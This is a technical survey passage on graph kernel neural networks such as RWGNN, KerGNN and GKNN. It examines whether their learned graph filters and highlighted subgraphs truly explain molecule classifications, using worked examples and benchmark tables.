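Computing the kernel directly would be expensive. For nitrobenzene and a filter with five nodes, the product graph has 45 nodes and its adjacency matrix has 2,025 entries. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis avoid building it. If $X$ and $A$ belong to the input, and $Z$ and $W$ hold the filter's node features and edge weights, then

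$$s^\top A_\times^p\, s = \sum_{j,k}\bigl[(ZX^\top)\odot(W^pZX^\top A^p)\bigr]_{jk},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The two matrices multiplied here have only five rows and nine columns. For a fixed number of filters of fixed size, the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes and edges in the input.

RWGNN counts only walks of up to $P$ steps. *Geometric Random Walk Graph Neural Networks via Implicit Layers* extends the model to walks of any length. Its geometric kernel multiplies a walk's weight by a constant $\lambda$ below 1 for each additional step. The sum over all lengths is finite if $\lambda$ is small enough, which for the triangle and the path means below $1/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.35.

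### KerGNN: filters against every neighbourhood

Feng and colleagues took their idea from image networks, which slide small filters over a picture and record how strongly each patch responds. In KerGNN, the counterpart of a patch is the subgraph $G_v$, which consists of a node $v$, its neighbours and all the edges between them. The response of filter $H_i$ becomes the $i$-th entry of the node's new vector:

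$$\phi_i(v) = K(G_v, H_i).$$

If a filter is the path oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen and the kernel counts only walks of length one, each nitrogen–oxygen bond in a neighbourhood adds 4 to the response. In nitrobenzene, the response is 8 for the nitrogen, whose neighbourhood contains both such bonds, and 4 for each oxygen, whose neighbourhood contains one. It is 0 for all six carbons, even the one attached to the nitrogen, because that carbon's neighbourhood does not include the oxygens. Unlike RWGNN, KerGNN records where in the molecule the filter matches.

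Neighbourhoods also distinguish the prism from K3,3. In the prism, two of each node's three neighbours are linked to each other, so $G_v$ has four edges and eight walks of length one. In K3,3, no two neighbours are linked, so $G_v$ has three edges and six such walks. Any filter with at least one edge therefore gives different responses to the two graphs. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a network of this type distinguishes every pair of graphs that message passing can distinguish, and some pairs that it cannot.

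The filters are continuous, as in RWGNN, and gradient descent trains their edge weights and node features together with the classifier. Feng and colleagues also test a variant, the deep random walk kernel, that learns a weight for each pair of input and filter nodes.

KerGNN layers can be stacked. The responses from one layer become the node features of the next, so a node's vector after two layers depends on a wider part of the graph. The second layer's filters are harder to read because their node features represent responses to the first layer's filters rather than elements. Feng and colleagues show that ordinary message passing is a special case of their design, with single-node filters and a suitable kernel. A deep KerGNN is therefore more like a standard GNN than drawings of its filters may suggest.

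Comparing every neighbourhood with every filter takes more time than one comparison with the whole graph. In Feng and colleagues' analysis, the time grows with the square of the number of nodes, or with its cube in the worst case, when every node is linked to every other. Molecules are far from that case, since an atom has only a few bonds.

### GKNN: filters that stay ordinary graphs

In *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (GKNN), Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues (2021) also compare filters with neighbourhoods, but they avoid fractional edges. Each edge in a filter, which they call a "structural mask", is either present or absent, and each node has one label from the data set, such as nitrogen. Training never differentiates the kernel, so GKNN can use any graph kernel. The main experiments use the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel.

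That kernel compares counts of node labels before and after relabelling, so it behaves differently from the random walk kernel. For example, it might compare the filter oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen with the neighbourhood of the nitrogen in nitrobenzene, which also includes a carbon. The original labels contribute 5 to the score, 4 from the oxygens and 1 from the nitrogens. After one round of relabelling, the oxygens still match and contribute 4, because their only neighbour in both graphs is a nitrogen. The nitrogens no longer match at all, because the filter's nitrogen lacks the carbon neighbour that nitrobenzene's has.

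#### The edit search

Gradient descent adjusts numbers by small amounts, so it can't adjust an edge, which is either present or absent. GKNN therefore changes its filters one edit at a time, by adding an edge, removing an edge or changing a node's label. After each edit, it keeps only the largest connected part of the filter, so filters can have fewer nodes than the maximum.

A six-node filter with seven possible node labels, as in MUTAG, has 15 possible edges and 51 possible single edits (15 to edges and 36 to labels). Checking every possible filter would be impractical, because there are $2^{15} \times 7^6$, or about 3.9 billion, before removing duplicates and disconnected graphs.

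In each training step, GKNN draws one edit at random for a filter $M$, which gives the candidate $M'$. It then estimates how the edit would change the loss:

$$\Delta = \sum_v \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial x(v)}\,\bigl(K(M',N(v)) - K(M,N(v))\bigr).$$

$N(v)$ is the neighbourhood of node $v$, and $x(v)$ is the filter's response there. The derivative comes from ordinary backpropagation through the classifier and shows whether a higher response at $v$ would raise or lower the loss. The bracketed term is the change in the response, which GKNN finds by computing the kernel before and after the edit. GKNN accepts the edit if $\Delta$ is zero or negative.

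For example, suppose a batch contains one mutagenic and one harmless compound. One more unit of response would change the loss by −0.3 for the mutagenic compound and by +0.2 for the harmless one. An edit that adds 6 units to the first and 4 to the second has

$$\Delta = -0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 4 = -1.0,$$

and GKNN accepts it. An edit that adds 4 and 7 units has $\Delta = +0.2$, and GKNN rejects it.

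The rule estimates an edit's effect on the loss from a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change. An edit can move a response by several units at once, so the real loss can go up even when $\Delta$ is negative. GKNN also accepts edits with no estimated effect, so a filter can keep changing in ways that make no difference to the prediction, and some of its edges or labels may be there by chance.

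GKNN learns a probability for each edge and each label so that it draws promising edits more often. It trains these probabilities using the same estimate $\Delta$. The search still becomes harder with more labels. NCI1 has 37, which raises the number of single edits for a six-node filter from 51 to 231, and Cosmo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on such data to the harder optimisation.

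#### Several layers and different filters

The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel needs discrete labels, but a GKNN layer gives each node a list of real numbers, one for each filter. Before the next layer, GKNN therefore uses k-means clustering to group the nodes in the current batch that have similar lists, and labels each node with its group number. This step is called quantisation. To keep the group numbers consistent between batches, k-means starts from the previous batch's group centres.

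Quantisation also blocks the gradient, so an earlier layer cannot be trained through a later one. Cosmo and colleagues therefore connect every layer directly to the classifier and train each layer's filters only through that connection. The labels in a second-layer filter are group numbers, which a chemist would have to translate back into structures before interpreting the filter.

Cosmo and colleagues noticed that different filters sometimes gave similar responses at the same nodes. To discourage this, they add a loss based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much several probability distributions differ. For each filter $i$, GKNN divides the responses at the nodes of a graph by their sum, which gives a distribution $P_i$ over the nodes. For $m$ filters, the standard form of the divergence is

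$$\text{JSD} = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i P_i\Bigr) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(P_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is low when a distribution concentrates on a few nodes. The loss in GKNN is the negative of this quantity without the averaging factors, multiplied by a small weight.

If two filters both respond only at the nitrogen of nitrobenzene, the divergence is zero. If one responds only at the nitrogen and the other only at one of the carbons, the divergence is one bit, the maximum for two filters. In a test on MUTAG, accuracy rose when Cosmo and colleagues added this loss. The loss compares only where the filters respond, not what they look like, so two nearly identical filters can go unpenalized if their strongest matches fall on different atoms.

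### From responses to a class

KerGNN and GKNN add up each filter's responses over all nodes to get one list for the graph. With the oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen filter and walks of length one, nitrobenzene's total is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16.

Adding the scores loses information about how the matches are distributed. 1,4-Dinitrosobenzene has two nitroso groups, each with one nitrogen–oxygen bond, on opposite sides of the ring. Its two nitrogens and two oxygens score 4 each, for a total of 16, the same as nitrobenzene. If the network kept the maximum instead, as ProtGNN+ and PIGNN do with their similarity scores, nitrobenzene would have 8 and dinitrosobenzene 4. Many weak matches can also add up to a large total, so the total alone doesn't show that the filter's pattern occurs anywhere in the graph.

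Besides the filter responses, KerGNN's list includes the sum of the original node features, which for a molecule gives the number of atoms of each element. If the classes differ in these counts, the classifier can use them and make little use of the filters, much as PGIB can bypass its prototypes.

In all three networks, Proszewska and Siddharth note, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) makes the final prediction. An MLP applies a linear layer, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and another linear layer. GKNN's MLP has two layers, which is enough for a filter to count for a class in one molecule and against it in another. Let $z_1$ be the total response of a nitro filter and $z_2$ that of a ring filter, and suppose that the logit for "mutagenic" is

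$$z_1 - 2\max(0,\ z_1 + z_2 - 10).$$

One more unit of nitro response raises the logit by one in a molecule with $z_1 = 4$ and $z_2 = 0$, but lowers it by one in a molecule with $z_1 = 4$ and $z_2 = 10$. A reader could not detect this reversal by looking at the filters and their responses.

Proszewska and Siddharth argue in an earlier paper, *Graph Kernel Convolutions for Interpretable Classification* (2024), that the MLP is unnecessary. Their network, GKConvIC, predicts with a single linear layer, so each filter has a fixed weight for each class. They assign the same number of filters to each class and give the linear layer the same starting weights as in the ProtoPNet version of PIGNN.

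GKConvIC also adds a contrastive loss to make the filters specific to their classes. Let $k^*$ be the strongest response of any filter of the correct class at any node, and let the sum run over all responses $k$ of the other classes' filters. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{k^*/\tau}}{e^{k^*/\tau} + \sum_k e^{k/\tau}},$$

with a constant $\tau$ that sets how sharply it separates high responses from low ones. The loss is small if at least one filter of the correct class matches some neighbourhood well and all the filters of the other classes match poorly everywhere. A filter that responds to everything is thus a disadvantage, which the random walk kernel alone does not ensure. XGKN, the network that Proszewska and Siddharth proposed in 2026, continues this work.

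### The three networks compared

| | RWGNN | KerGNN | GKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input compared with a filter | The whole graph | The neighbourhood of each node | The neighbourhood of each node |
| Kernel | Random walk | Random walk | Any; mostly Weisfeiler-Lehman |
| Edges of a filter | Non-negative weights | Continuous weights | Present or absent |
| Nodes of a filter | Learned vectors | Learned vectors | Labels from the data (first layer) |
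| Training of the filters | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | Randomised single edits |

Because the first two are differentiable, they train quickly, but their filters need not look like any graph in the data. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* (2020) objected that the learned graphs can in principle have an edge between every pair of nodes and would then not necessarily be interpretable. GKNN avoids fractional edges but takes longer to train. On one processor core, Cosmo and colleagues' training runs averaged 1.4 hours on MUTAG and 21 hours on the much larger NCI1. They point out that graph kernels lack widely available GPU implementations, so part of this time may be due to the software rather than the method.

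All three papers reported accuracy close to standard GNNs, though results varied widely between data sets. RWGNN reached 89.2% on MUTAG, against 84.7% for GIN, the best message-passing network in that comparison. On NCI1 it reached only 73.9%, against 80.0% for GIN and 84.8% for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel with a standard classifier. RWGNN limited to walks of length one did better than the versions with longer walks on five of ten data sets, which Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis found surprising. Single edges and node features seem to have been enough on those data sets.

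KerGNN did better on NCI1, reaching 82.8% with two layers and the deep random walk kernel. With a single layer and the ordinary kernel, the design that is easiest to read, it reached only 74.3%. GKNN reached 85.7% on MUTAG and 71.5% on NCI1. Cosmo and colleagues also retrained RWGNN and measured 82.5% on MUTAG, almost seven points below the original result, so small differences between papers on that data set mean little.

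Proszewska and Siddharth (2024) compared the networks on the same data splits. Two of the five data sets, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, contain proteins, and the other three contain social networks.

| Data set | RWGNN | KerGNN (one layer) | GKNN | GKConvIC (linear layer, random walk kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 74.7% | 75.8% | 70.9% | 74.0% |
| ENZYMES | 57.6% | 62.1% | 29.3% | 59.0% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 70.8% | 74.4% | 70.6% | 71.5% |
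| IMDB-MULTI | 48.8% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
| COLLAB | 71.9% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 62.8% |

Most of the standard deviations are between two and six points, so on four of the five data sets the linear layer causes little or no detectable loss of accuracy. The exception is COLLAB, where GKConvIC is about eight points behind the one-layer KerGNN. GKNN's result on ENZYMES is poor, though above the 17% or so that guessing among six classes would give. A version of GKConvIC with discrete filters did even worse there, at 22.1%, and Proszewska and Siddharth attribute its lower accuracy to the instability of the edit search.

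## What can be read from a learned graph filter?

A graph filter has nodes and edges throughout training, so anyone can draw it directly, without the projection step that causes many of the faults in prototype drawings. Cosmo and colleagues compare GKNN's filters with those of image networks, which researchers visualise to see which shapes they respond to. Feng and colleagues claim that KerGNN's trained filters "can reveal the local graph structures of the dataset".

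A drawing of a filter shows every node and edge, but the network uses only what the kernel extracts from them. With the random walk kernel, two filters that look quite different can produce the same kernel value for every input graph, which makes them interchangeable in the network.

### What the kernel takes from a filter

Suppose that the nodes have no features, so every entry of $s$ is 1. The adjacency matrix of the product graph is then $A_G \otimes A_H$, which contains every product of an entry of $A_G$ (the input) and an entry of $A_H$ (the filter). The kernel at length $p$ splits into two factors:

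$$K_p(G,H) = \mathbf{1}^\top (A_G \otimes A_H)^p\, \mathbf{1} = (\mathbf{1}^\top A_G^p\, \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top A_H^p\, \mathbf{1}) = w_p(G)\, w_p(H),$$

where $w_p$ is the number of walks of length $p$. This is why a filter's shape matters only through its walk counts.

The triangular prism and K3,3 both have $6 \times 3^p$ walks of length $p$. If a network uses either graph as a filter and the input is a triangle, the scores are as follows.

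| Length | Walks in the prism or K3,3 | Walks in the triangle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 108 |
| 2 | 54 | 12 | 648 |
| Sum | | | 774 |

The prism and K3,3 filters both score 774, and they would also agree on any other input. The network would therefore behave in exactly the same way with either filter, even though K3,3 has no triangles. A reader who saw a drawing of the prism might wrongly conclude that the network detects triangles.

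Training also does not favor one of the two graphs over the other. In both, a small increase in any of the 15 possible edge weights adds walks of length two at the same rate, 12 per unit of weight, whether or not the edge is already there. For every other walk length, the rate is also the same across all edges and both graphs.

KerGNN can distinguish the prism from K3,3 when they are inputs, because it compares neighbourhoods, and the two graphs' neighbourhoods have different walk counts. But it compares each neighbourhood with the whole filter, so a prism filter and a K3,3 filter still give the same response at every node.

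The details differ between networks:

- **RWGNN** learns features for the filter's nodes even if the data has none. These features turn the filter's walk count into a weighted count, which is still a single number for each length. Batch normalisation then removes even that number, because it divides each score by the spread of that score across the batch. Without node features in the data, every filter with at least one edge therefore passes essentially the same values to the classifier (apart from a possible change of sign), and its drawing says nothing about the prediction.
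- **KerGNN** adds up the scores for different lengths, so a filter can at least determine how much each length counts. The derivation covers its ordinary kernel, but not the deep variant with learned weights for pairs of nodes.
- **XGKN** counts only walks that start at the centre of a neighbourhood, as Proszewska and Siddharth define it. This changes the input's factor but leaves the filter's factor as it was.
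- **GKNN** mostly uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which doesn't count walks. It can distinguish graphs whose nodes have different numbers of neighbours, but it also gives the prism and K3,3 identical scores when their nodes have no labels. A kernel that counts small subgraphs such as triangles would tell the two apart.

In Proszewska and Siddharth's tests on synthetic graphs without node features, each KerGNN filter acts through one number per walk length.

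### What node features add

With node features, a filter has more ways to affect the score. Lee, Zhao and Akoglu (2024), in *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel*, rewrite RWGNN's kernel as

$$K_p(G,H) = \sum_{i,j}\bigl[(X_G^\top A_G^p X_G) \odot (X_H^\top A_H^p X_H)\bigr]_{ij}.$$

A filter acts only through its matrices $X_H^\top A_H^p X_H$, whose size depends on the number of features, not the number of nodes. If the features record elements, these matrices count the walks of length $p$ for each pair of starting and ending elements.

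For a six-node filter with three elements, training adjusts 15 edge weights and 18 feature values, 33 in total. Each walk length from 0 to 2 gives a symmetric three-by-three matrix with at most six different entries, so the three matrices contain at most 18 different numbers. Many different filters must therefore produce the same matrices.

The kernel compares only the two ends of a walk, so a filter with the wrong atom in the middle can score well. For example, if the input is the oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen path of a nitro group, a filter with the same path can score well, but so can a chain of three oxygens.

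| Length | Filter O–N–O | Filter O–O–O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Sum | 33 | 30 |

For walks of length two, the wrong filter scores higher because all its walks start and end at an oxygen. Only the walks of length one show the difference, and the correct filter scores just 33 to the wrong filter's 30.

Lee and colleagues therefore require a match at every step. With that change, the chain of oxygens scores 6, 0 and 0, so the correct filter scores higher overall, by 33 to 6. They tested both kernels on 100 graphs whose nodes formed two groups of different colours, with edges only between the groups. A single filter had to learn a small two-coloured pattern and was trained only to maximise the score for walks of length two. It never learned the pattern with RWGNN's kernel and always did with the new one. When the objective included all lengths up to two, the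 filter learned the pattern 26% of the time with RWGNN's kernel, and with lengths up to three it always did.

Requiring a match at every step still does not separate some graphs. Suppose the prism has nitrogen at two corners joined by an edge between the triangles and carbon at the other four, while K3,3 has one nitrogen in each group and carbon elsewhere. Every node in either graph then has one nitrogen neighbour and two carbon neighbours. The two graphs therefore have the same number of walks for every sequence of elements, and both Lee and colleagues' kernel and GKNN's Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel treat them as the same filter.

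Classification accuracy is a poor guide to these differences. Lee and colleagues trained KerGNN with each kernel on ten data sets. With the new kernel, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.0% on MUTAG and from 71.6% to 72.3% on NCI1, but fell from 47.3% to 44.0% on ENZYMES. Most of the changes were within a standard deviation. A network can evidently classify molecules about equally well whether or not its filters account for the atoms in the middle of a walk.

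### Walks that go back and forth

A walk can go back along the edge it has just used, which is called tottering. A ring of six carbons has 384 walks of length six, but only 12 go round the ring (six starting points and two directions). The others turn back at least once. A high score for long walks is therefore only weak evidence of a ring, although a reader would see a ring in the drawing.

Tottering also lets a small filter match structures that it doesn't contain. Suppose the filter is a single nitrogen–oxygen bond and the input is again the path oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen. At length two, the filter's only walks go along the bond and back, and the score is 6. Two of the six matches pair the filter's walk from its one oxygen to the nitrogen and back with a walk between two different oxygens in the input. Comparing the elements at every step doesn't rule out these matches, because the sequence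 is oxygen, nitrogen, oxygen in both walks.

In *Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) suspect that tottering, in which walks revisit nodes, spoils learned filters. They used Lee and colleagues' kernel to train a single filter to be as similar as possible to one six-node graph. The filter tended towards a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes and every feature at its maximum of 1. They suggest that tottering caused this.

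A simpler explanation is that random walk scores have no upper limit and, when features are non-negative, adding an edge or increasing a feature value never lowers them. Training that only maximises the score will therefore increase every weight as far as possible, even if the kernel excludes tottering walks.

Wang and colleagues' own network, GOMKCN, avoids this problem by matching nodes instead of counting walks. It describes each node by its features and by the summed features at the ends of all walks of one step, two steps and so on from it. It then pairs the nodes of a neighbourhood one by one with the most similar unused nodes of the filter and adds up the similarities. Each pair's similarity has a fixed maximum, so no filter can score higher than an exact copy of the neighbourhood. In the same test, GOMKCN's filter reproduced the target graph.

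Wang and colleagues conclude that their node descriptions are unique for graphs of this kind, including those whose features are all 1. The prism and K3,3 are a counterexample. If every feature is 1, every node in both graphs has the description 1, 3, 9 and so on, so a K3,3 filter gives a prism the maximum score. The uniqueness proof requires the matrix of descriptions to have full rank, but here its rank is one. Random test graphs rarely have this much symmetry, which may be why the problem did not appear.

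### Drawing a filter with fractional edges

Proszewska and Siddharth describe the filters of both KerGNN and GKNN as "explicit graph structures", but a reader still has to convert a KerGNN filter's table of numbers into edges and elements.

Wang and colleagues draw an edge if its weight exceeds 0.5. The drawing can depend heavily on this threshold. For example, a six-node filter without node features could have a weight of 0.6 on all 15 possible edges. A threshold of 0.5 would produce a drawing with an edge between every pair of nodes, while a threshold of 0.7 would produce six isolated nodes. The weights at each node add up to 3, so the filter's weighted number of walks of length $p$ is $6 \times 3^p$, the same as for the prism and K3,3. The random walk kernel therefore treats the filter and those two graphs as the same, but it would treat either drawing as a different filter. The first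 drawing has $6 \times 5^p$ walks of length $p$, and the second has no walks of length 1 or more.

For RWGNN, no fixed threshold makes sense. Doubling all the edge weights of a filter multiplies its score at length $p$ by $2^p$, and batch normalisation cancels that factor. A filter with weights of 0.4 therefore has the same effect on the prediction as one with weights of 0.8, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all the edges of the first and none of the second. Lee and colleagues instead remove the edges with the smallest weights, which gives the same drawing after rescaling, but someone still has to decide how many edges to keep.

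Node features need a similar translation. A filter node with the features (0.5, 0, 0.5) is half carbon and half oxygen, so drawing it as the nearest element means choosing one of the two arbitrarily. A node with (1,1,1) matches every element equally well, and no single element represents it. The kernel also responds to the size of the features. A node with (2,0,0) looks like a carbon but counts twice as much. In RWGNN, a neural layer first transforms the input's features, so a reader must also work out which element each learned vector corresponds to. Wang and colleagues display three features as a colour instead of naming anything, which suits their artificial data but not a molecule.

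One way to check a drawing would be to put the rounded filter back into the network and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the rounding has altered something that affects them, and the drawing shows a different filter from the one that produced the original predictions.

GKNN's first-layer filters need no such check because they are ordinary labelled graphs. However, their edges may be less settled than their labels. Cosmo and colleagues tracked filters through training and found that the labels converged earlier than the edges, which they attribute to the labels' larger effect on the kernel score.

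### Do filters find known motifs?

Cosmo and colleagues tested GKNN on five synthetic tasks, each with its own motif, such as a ring or a wheel. Each data set had 2,000 graphs, made in pairs. Both graphs in a pair were built from the same random graph. One had the motif attached to it, and the other had a second random graph attached, with as many nodes and edges as the motif. The network had to identify which graphs had the motif attached, and it could not do so by counting the nodes or the edges within the attached part.

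For each task, Cosmo and colleagues show the filter with the strongest response. These filters closely resemble the motifs, although those for the ring and the wheel, for example, have a few missing or misplaced edges. This is good evidence that the edit search can find a planted motif, since it could have found another structure that separates the classes. But each network had eight filters, and the pictures show only one, which may not be the one that matters most for the prediction.

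For MUTAG, they chose filters by influence instead. They trained a network with 16 filters, set the response of one filter at a time to zero and measured how much the classification loss increased. The drawings show the four filters with the largest increases. This measures influence more directly than response strength does, but two filters that detect much the same thing could both rank low, as with duplicate prototypes. A response of zero may also be unlike any input the classifier was trained on, so part of the increase may come from the unusual input.

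A second network with different starting values learned similar filters, so the four filters were not an accident of one run. But both networks learned from the same molecules, so both could have learned a pattern that separates the classes by chance. Cosmo and colleagues do not match the four filters to particular chemical groups or compare them with the nitro groups and carbon rings that usually serve as ground truth for MUTAG.

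The evidence for KerGNN is also visual. In a news article about the network, He (2022) describes visualisations of its filters and output graphs as a gain in transparency. A filter that resembles a common structure supports Feng and colleagues' claim about the data set. But it does not show that the network depends on the details in the picture, because the random walk kernel would give the same scores to any other filter with the same matrices.

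To test GOMKCN, Wang and colleagues generated 8,000 graphs, each with a 25-node random graph and one of four motifs that determined its class. They gave the network four filters with six nodes each and kept only the strongest response to each filter. The network classified every test graph correctly, and the four filters closely matched the four motifs.

This is a harder test than GKNN's, and it shows all the filters instead of a selection. However, the experimenters knew the number of motifs and provided exactly that many filters. Every node also had three random features, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether a motif had the same features each time it occurred. If it did, the network could have recognised the motifs partly by their features, and its success would be weaker evidence that it recognised their shapes.

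In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues used more filters than there were motifs to find. They hid ten copies each of four six-node motifs in a graph with 1,000 nodes and trained eight filters, without labels, to represent the most common neighbourhoods. Four filters reproduced the motifs, three looked like random pieces of the surrounding graph, and one looked like part of a motif. Wang and colleagues could sort the filters this way because they had planted the motifs, but a chemist with eight filters from a real data set would have no list of motifs to compare them with.

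Lee and colleagues report clear failures with RWGNN's kernel, also without labels. They tested it on chains of coloured triangles with two recurring patterns. With two, three or four filters, it recovered neither pattern, and the filters often had the same colour at every node. Their own kernel, with four filters and a penalty for similar filters, recovered both patterns 74% of the time. In another test, all 100 training graphs were identical and every node had three neighbours. The filter learned with RWGNN's kernel was about 4.4 edits away from the correct graph on average. Giving each node a unique feature reduced the distance to 3.9 with Lee and colleagues' kernel but did not help RWGNN's.

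These filters were trained to maximise similarity, which favours common colours and many edges, so the failures may not carry over to filters trained to classify. The failures still show that a differentiable filter won't necessarily resemble the data, even when the data are a single graph. Proszewska and Siddharth later measured how far the filters of trained classifiers are from the known motifs, as discussed below.

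Because the kernel is an explicit formula, a reader can also test any detail of a drawn filter. If the filter contains a ring, the reader can remove one of the ring's edges, recompute the responses and see which predictions change. Rewiring a prism filter into K3,3 would leave the responses unchanged, which would show that the network had not been using the triangles. The pictures of GKNN's and GOMKCN's filters are presented without such a test, so they show that a filter looks like a motif but not which of its edges affect the predictions.

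## Do the highlighted subgraphs explain the prediction?

The highlighted subgraphs of prototype networks explain some predictions, but the networks' design does not guarantee that they will. Zhang and colleagues showed molecules in which ProtGNN had highlighted nitro groups, and wrote that such explanations are used in the model's computation and are "always faithful to the classification decisions". Christiansen and colleagues tested prototype networks in 2023 and found that random pieces of a graph sometimes did as well as the highlighted ones, and in one case far better.

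### Highlighted subgraphs against random ones

Christiansen and colleagues trained ProtGNN, the ProtoPNet and TesNet versions of PIGNN (PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T), and GISST, a network without prototypes. GISST learns an importance score for every edge, with a penalty that keeps most scores low. Its explanation consists of the highest-scoring edges that together connect a set number of nodes. The researchers used four data sets (BBBP, MUTAG, BA-2motifs and BAMultiShapes), trained on 80% of each, tested on 10%, and averaged the results of five runs.

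They measured sufficiency with Fid⁻, necessity with Fid⁺, and the change in the predicted probabilities with unfaithfulness. With $G$ for the whole graph and $E$ for the explanation, unfaithfulness is

$$\text{Unf} = 1 - \exp\Bigl(-\sum_y p(y \mid G)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid G)}{p(y \mid E)}\Bigr).$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If a network gives one of two classes a probability of 90% for the whole molecule and 60% for the explanation, the sum is about 0.23 and the unfaithfulness about 0.20.

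It is hard to say whether 0.20 is good or bad, so Christiansen and colleagues computed the same measures for random subgraphs of the same size as the explanations. Each cell below gives the value for the explanation, then the value for the random subgraph.

| Data set | Network | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) | Fid⁺ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
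| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| BA-2motifs | PIGNN+P | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| BA-2motifs | PIGNN+T | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
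| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+P | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+T | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |

ProtGNN is missing from the synthetic data sets because it classified them so poorly that its scores would have meant little.

The best evidence that highlighted subgraphs explain the prediction comes from PIGNN+P on BBBP. The network's prediction changed for about 14 of the 204 test compounds when its input was only the highlighted subgraph, and for about 41 when its input was a random subgraph. The standard deviations are about three points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

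On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both get a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00. Almost any piece of the molecule left the probabilities nearly unchanged, so the score can't show whether ProtGNN chose a good one. ProtGNN's Fid⁻ of 0.10 shows that some predictions still changed, which is possible only if the probabilities for those molecules were close to 50%. For example, a fall from 51% to 49% changes the predicted class but gives an unfaithfulness of just 0.0008. A network that is never confident would therefore get a nearly perfect score for any explanation. ProtGNN beats the random subgraphs on Fid⁻ and Fid⁺, but with about 19 test molecules per run, these gaps amount to one to three molecules.

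PIGNN+P classified every graph in BA-2motifs correctly, yet removing the highlighted subgraph changed only 1% of its predictions, compared with 50% when a random subgraph was removed. The graph without its highlighted part was almost always enough for the model to produce the same label. PIGNN+T did much better on the same data, so the choice of similarity function and losses affects the explanations as well as accuracy.

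In eight of the ten rows, the explanation was more sufficient than a random subgraph. It was more necessary in only five, and in three of those by 0.03 or less. (Christiansen and colleagues write that the networks are better at necessary explanations, but this reverses the terms as they define them.)

A tie with a random subgraph doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. If an explanation covers 14 of a molecule's 18 atoms, any other set of 14 atoms includes at least ten of the same ones. PIGNN's neighbourhoods can be this large in MUTAG, so a tie may only show that the explanation is too big to be informative. Methods without prototypes can also fail to beat random subgraphs. GISST's explanations for BBBP, for example, were worse than random on all three averages.

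### Is it enough to be faithful to the prototypes?

Christiansen and colleagues blame the inexact translation of prototypes into nodes and edges. The scores themselves are faithful. In the earlier ProtGNN example, prototype A1 did contribute 2.40 to a logit of 3.09.

But this holds for any network with a linear final layer, including one whose inputs nobody can interpret. The number 2.40 helps a chemist only if she knows what A1 stands for and which part of the molecule resembles it. Zhang and colleagues made their claim about pictures that show both, so faithfulness to the scores supports only a much weaker claim. The scores themselves can also mislead. Given the masking test by Liu and colleagues, we can't assume that ProtGNN's top-ranked prototypes explain its predictions.

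How much a highlighted subgraph leaves out depends on the network. The basic ProtGNN computes its scores from the whole graph, so any smaller subgraph omits part of what the scores are based on. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for ordinary GNNs that never give two different inputs the same embedding. For these networks, a perfectly faithful explanation is uninformative because it has to include everything the message passing can reach.

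ProtGNN+ does better because it computes the score from the embedding of the selected part. However, its selector uses node embeddings that already reflect the surrounding atoms, so atoms outside the selected part can influence the selection, and the picture doesn't show this. If someone cuts out the selected part and runs the network on it, the selector may choose differently. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes this behaviour in other self-explaining networks. Given their own explanation as input, they produce a different one, although the two differ mainly in edges that don't matter for the label.

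PIGNN is the most favourable case, because its picture includes every atom whose features could have influenced the best-matching node. But the picture explains only one prototype's score, and the prediction depends on all the scores, including low ones for the prototypes of other classes. A highlighted neighbourhood cannot show that the rest of the molecule contained nothing similar to those prototypes.

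### Cut-out pieces are unfamiliar inputs

Part of the fault may lie with the test, because cut-out pieces are unlike the graphs in the training data.

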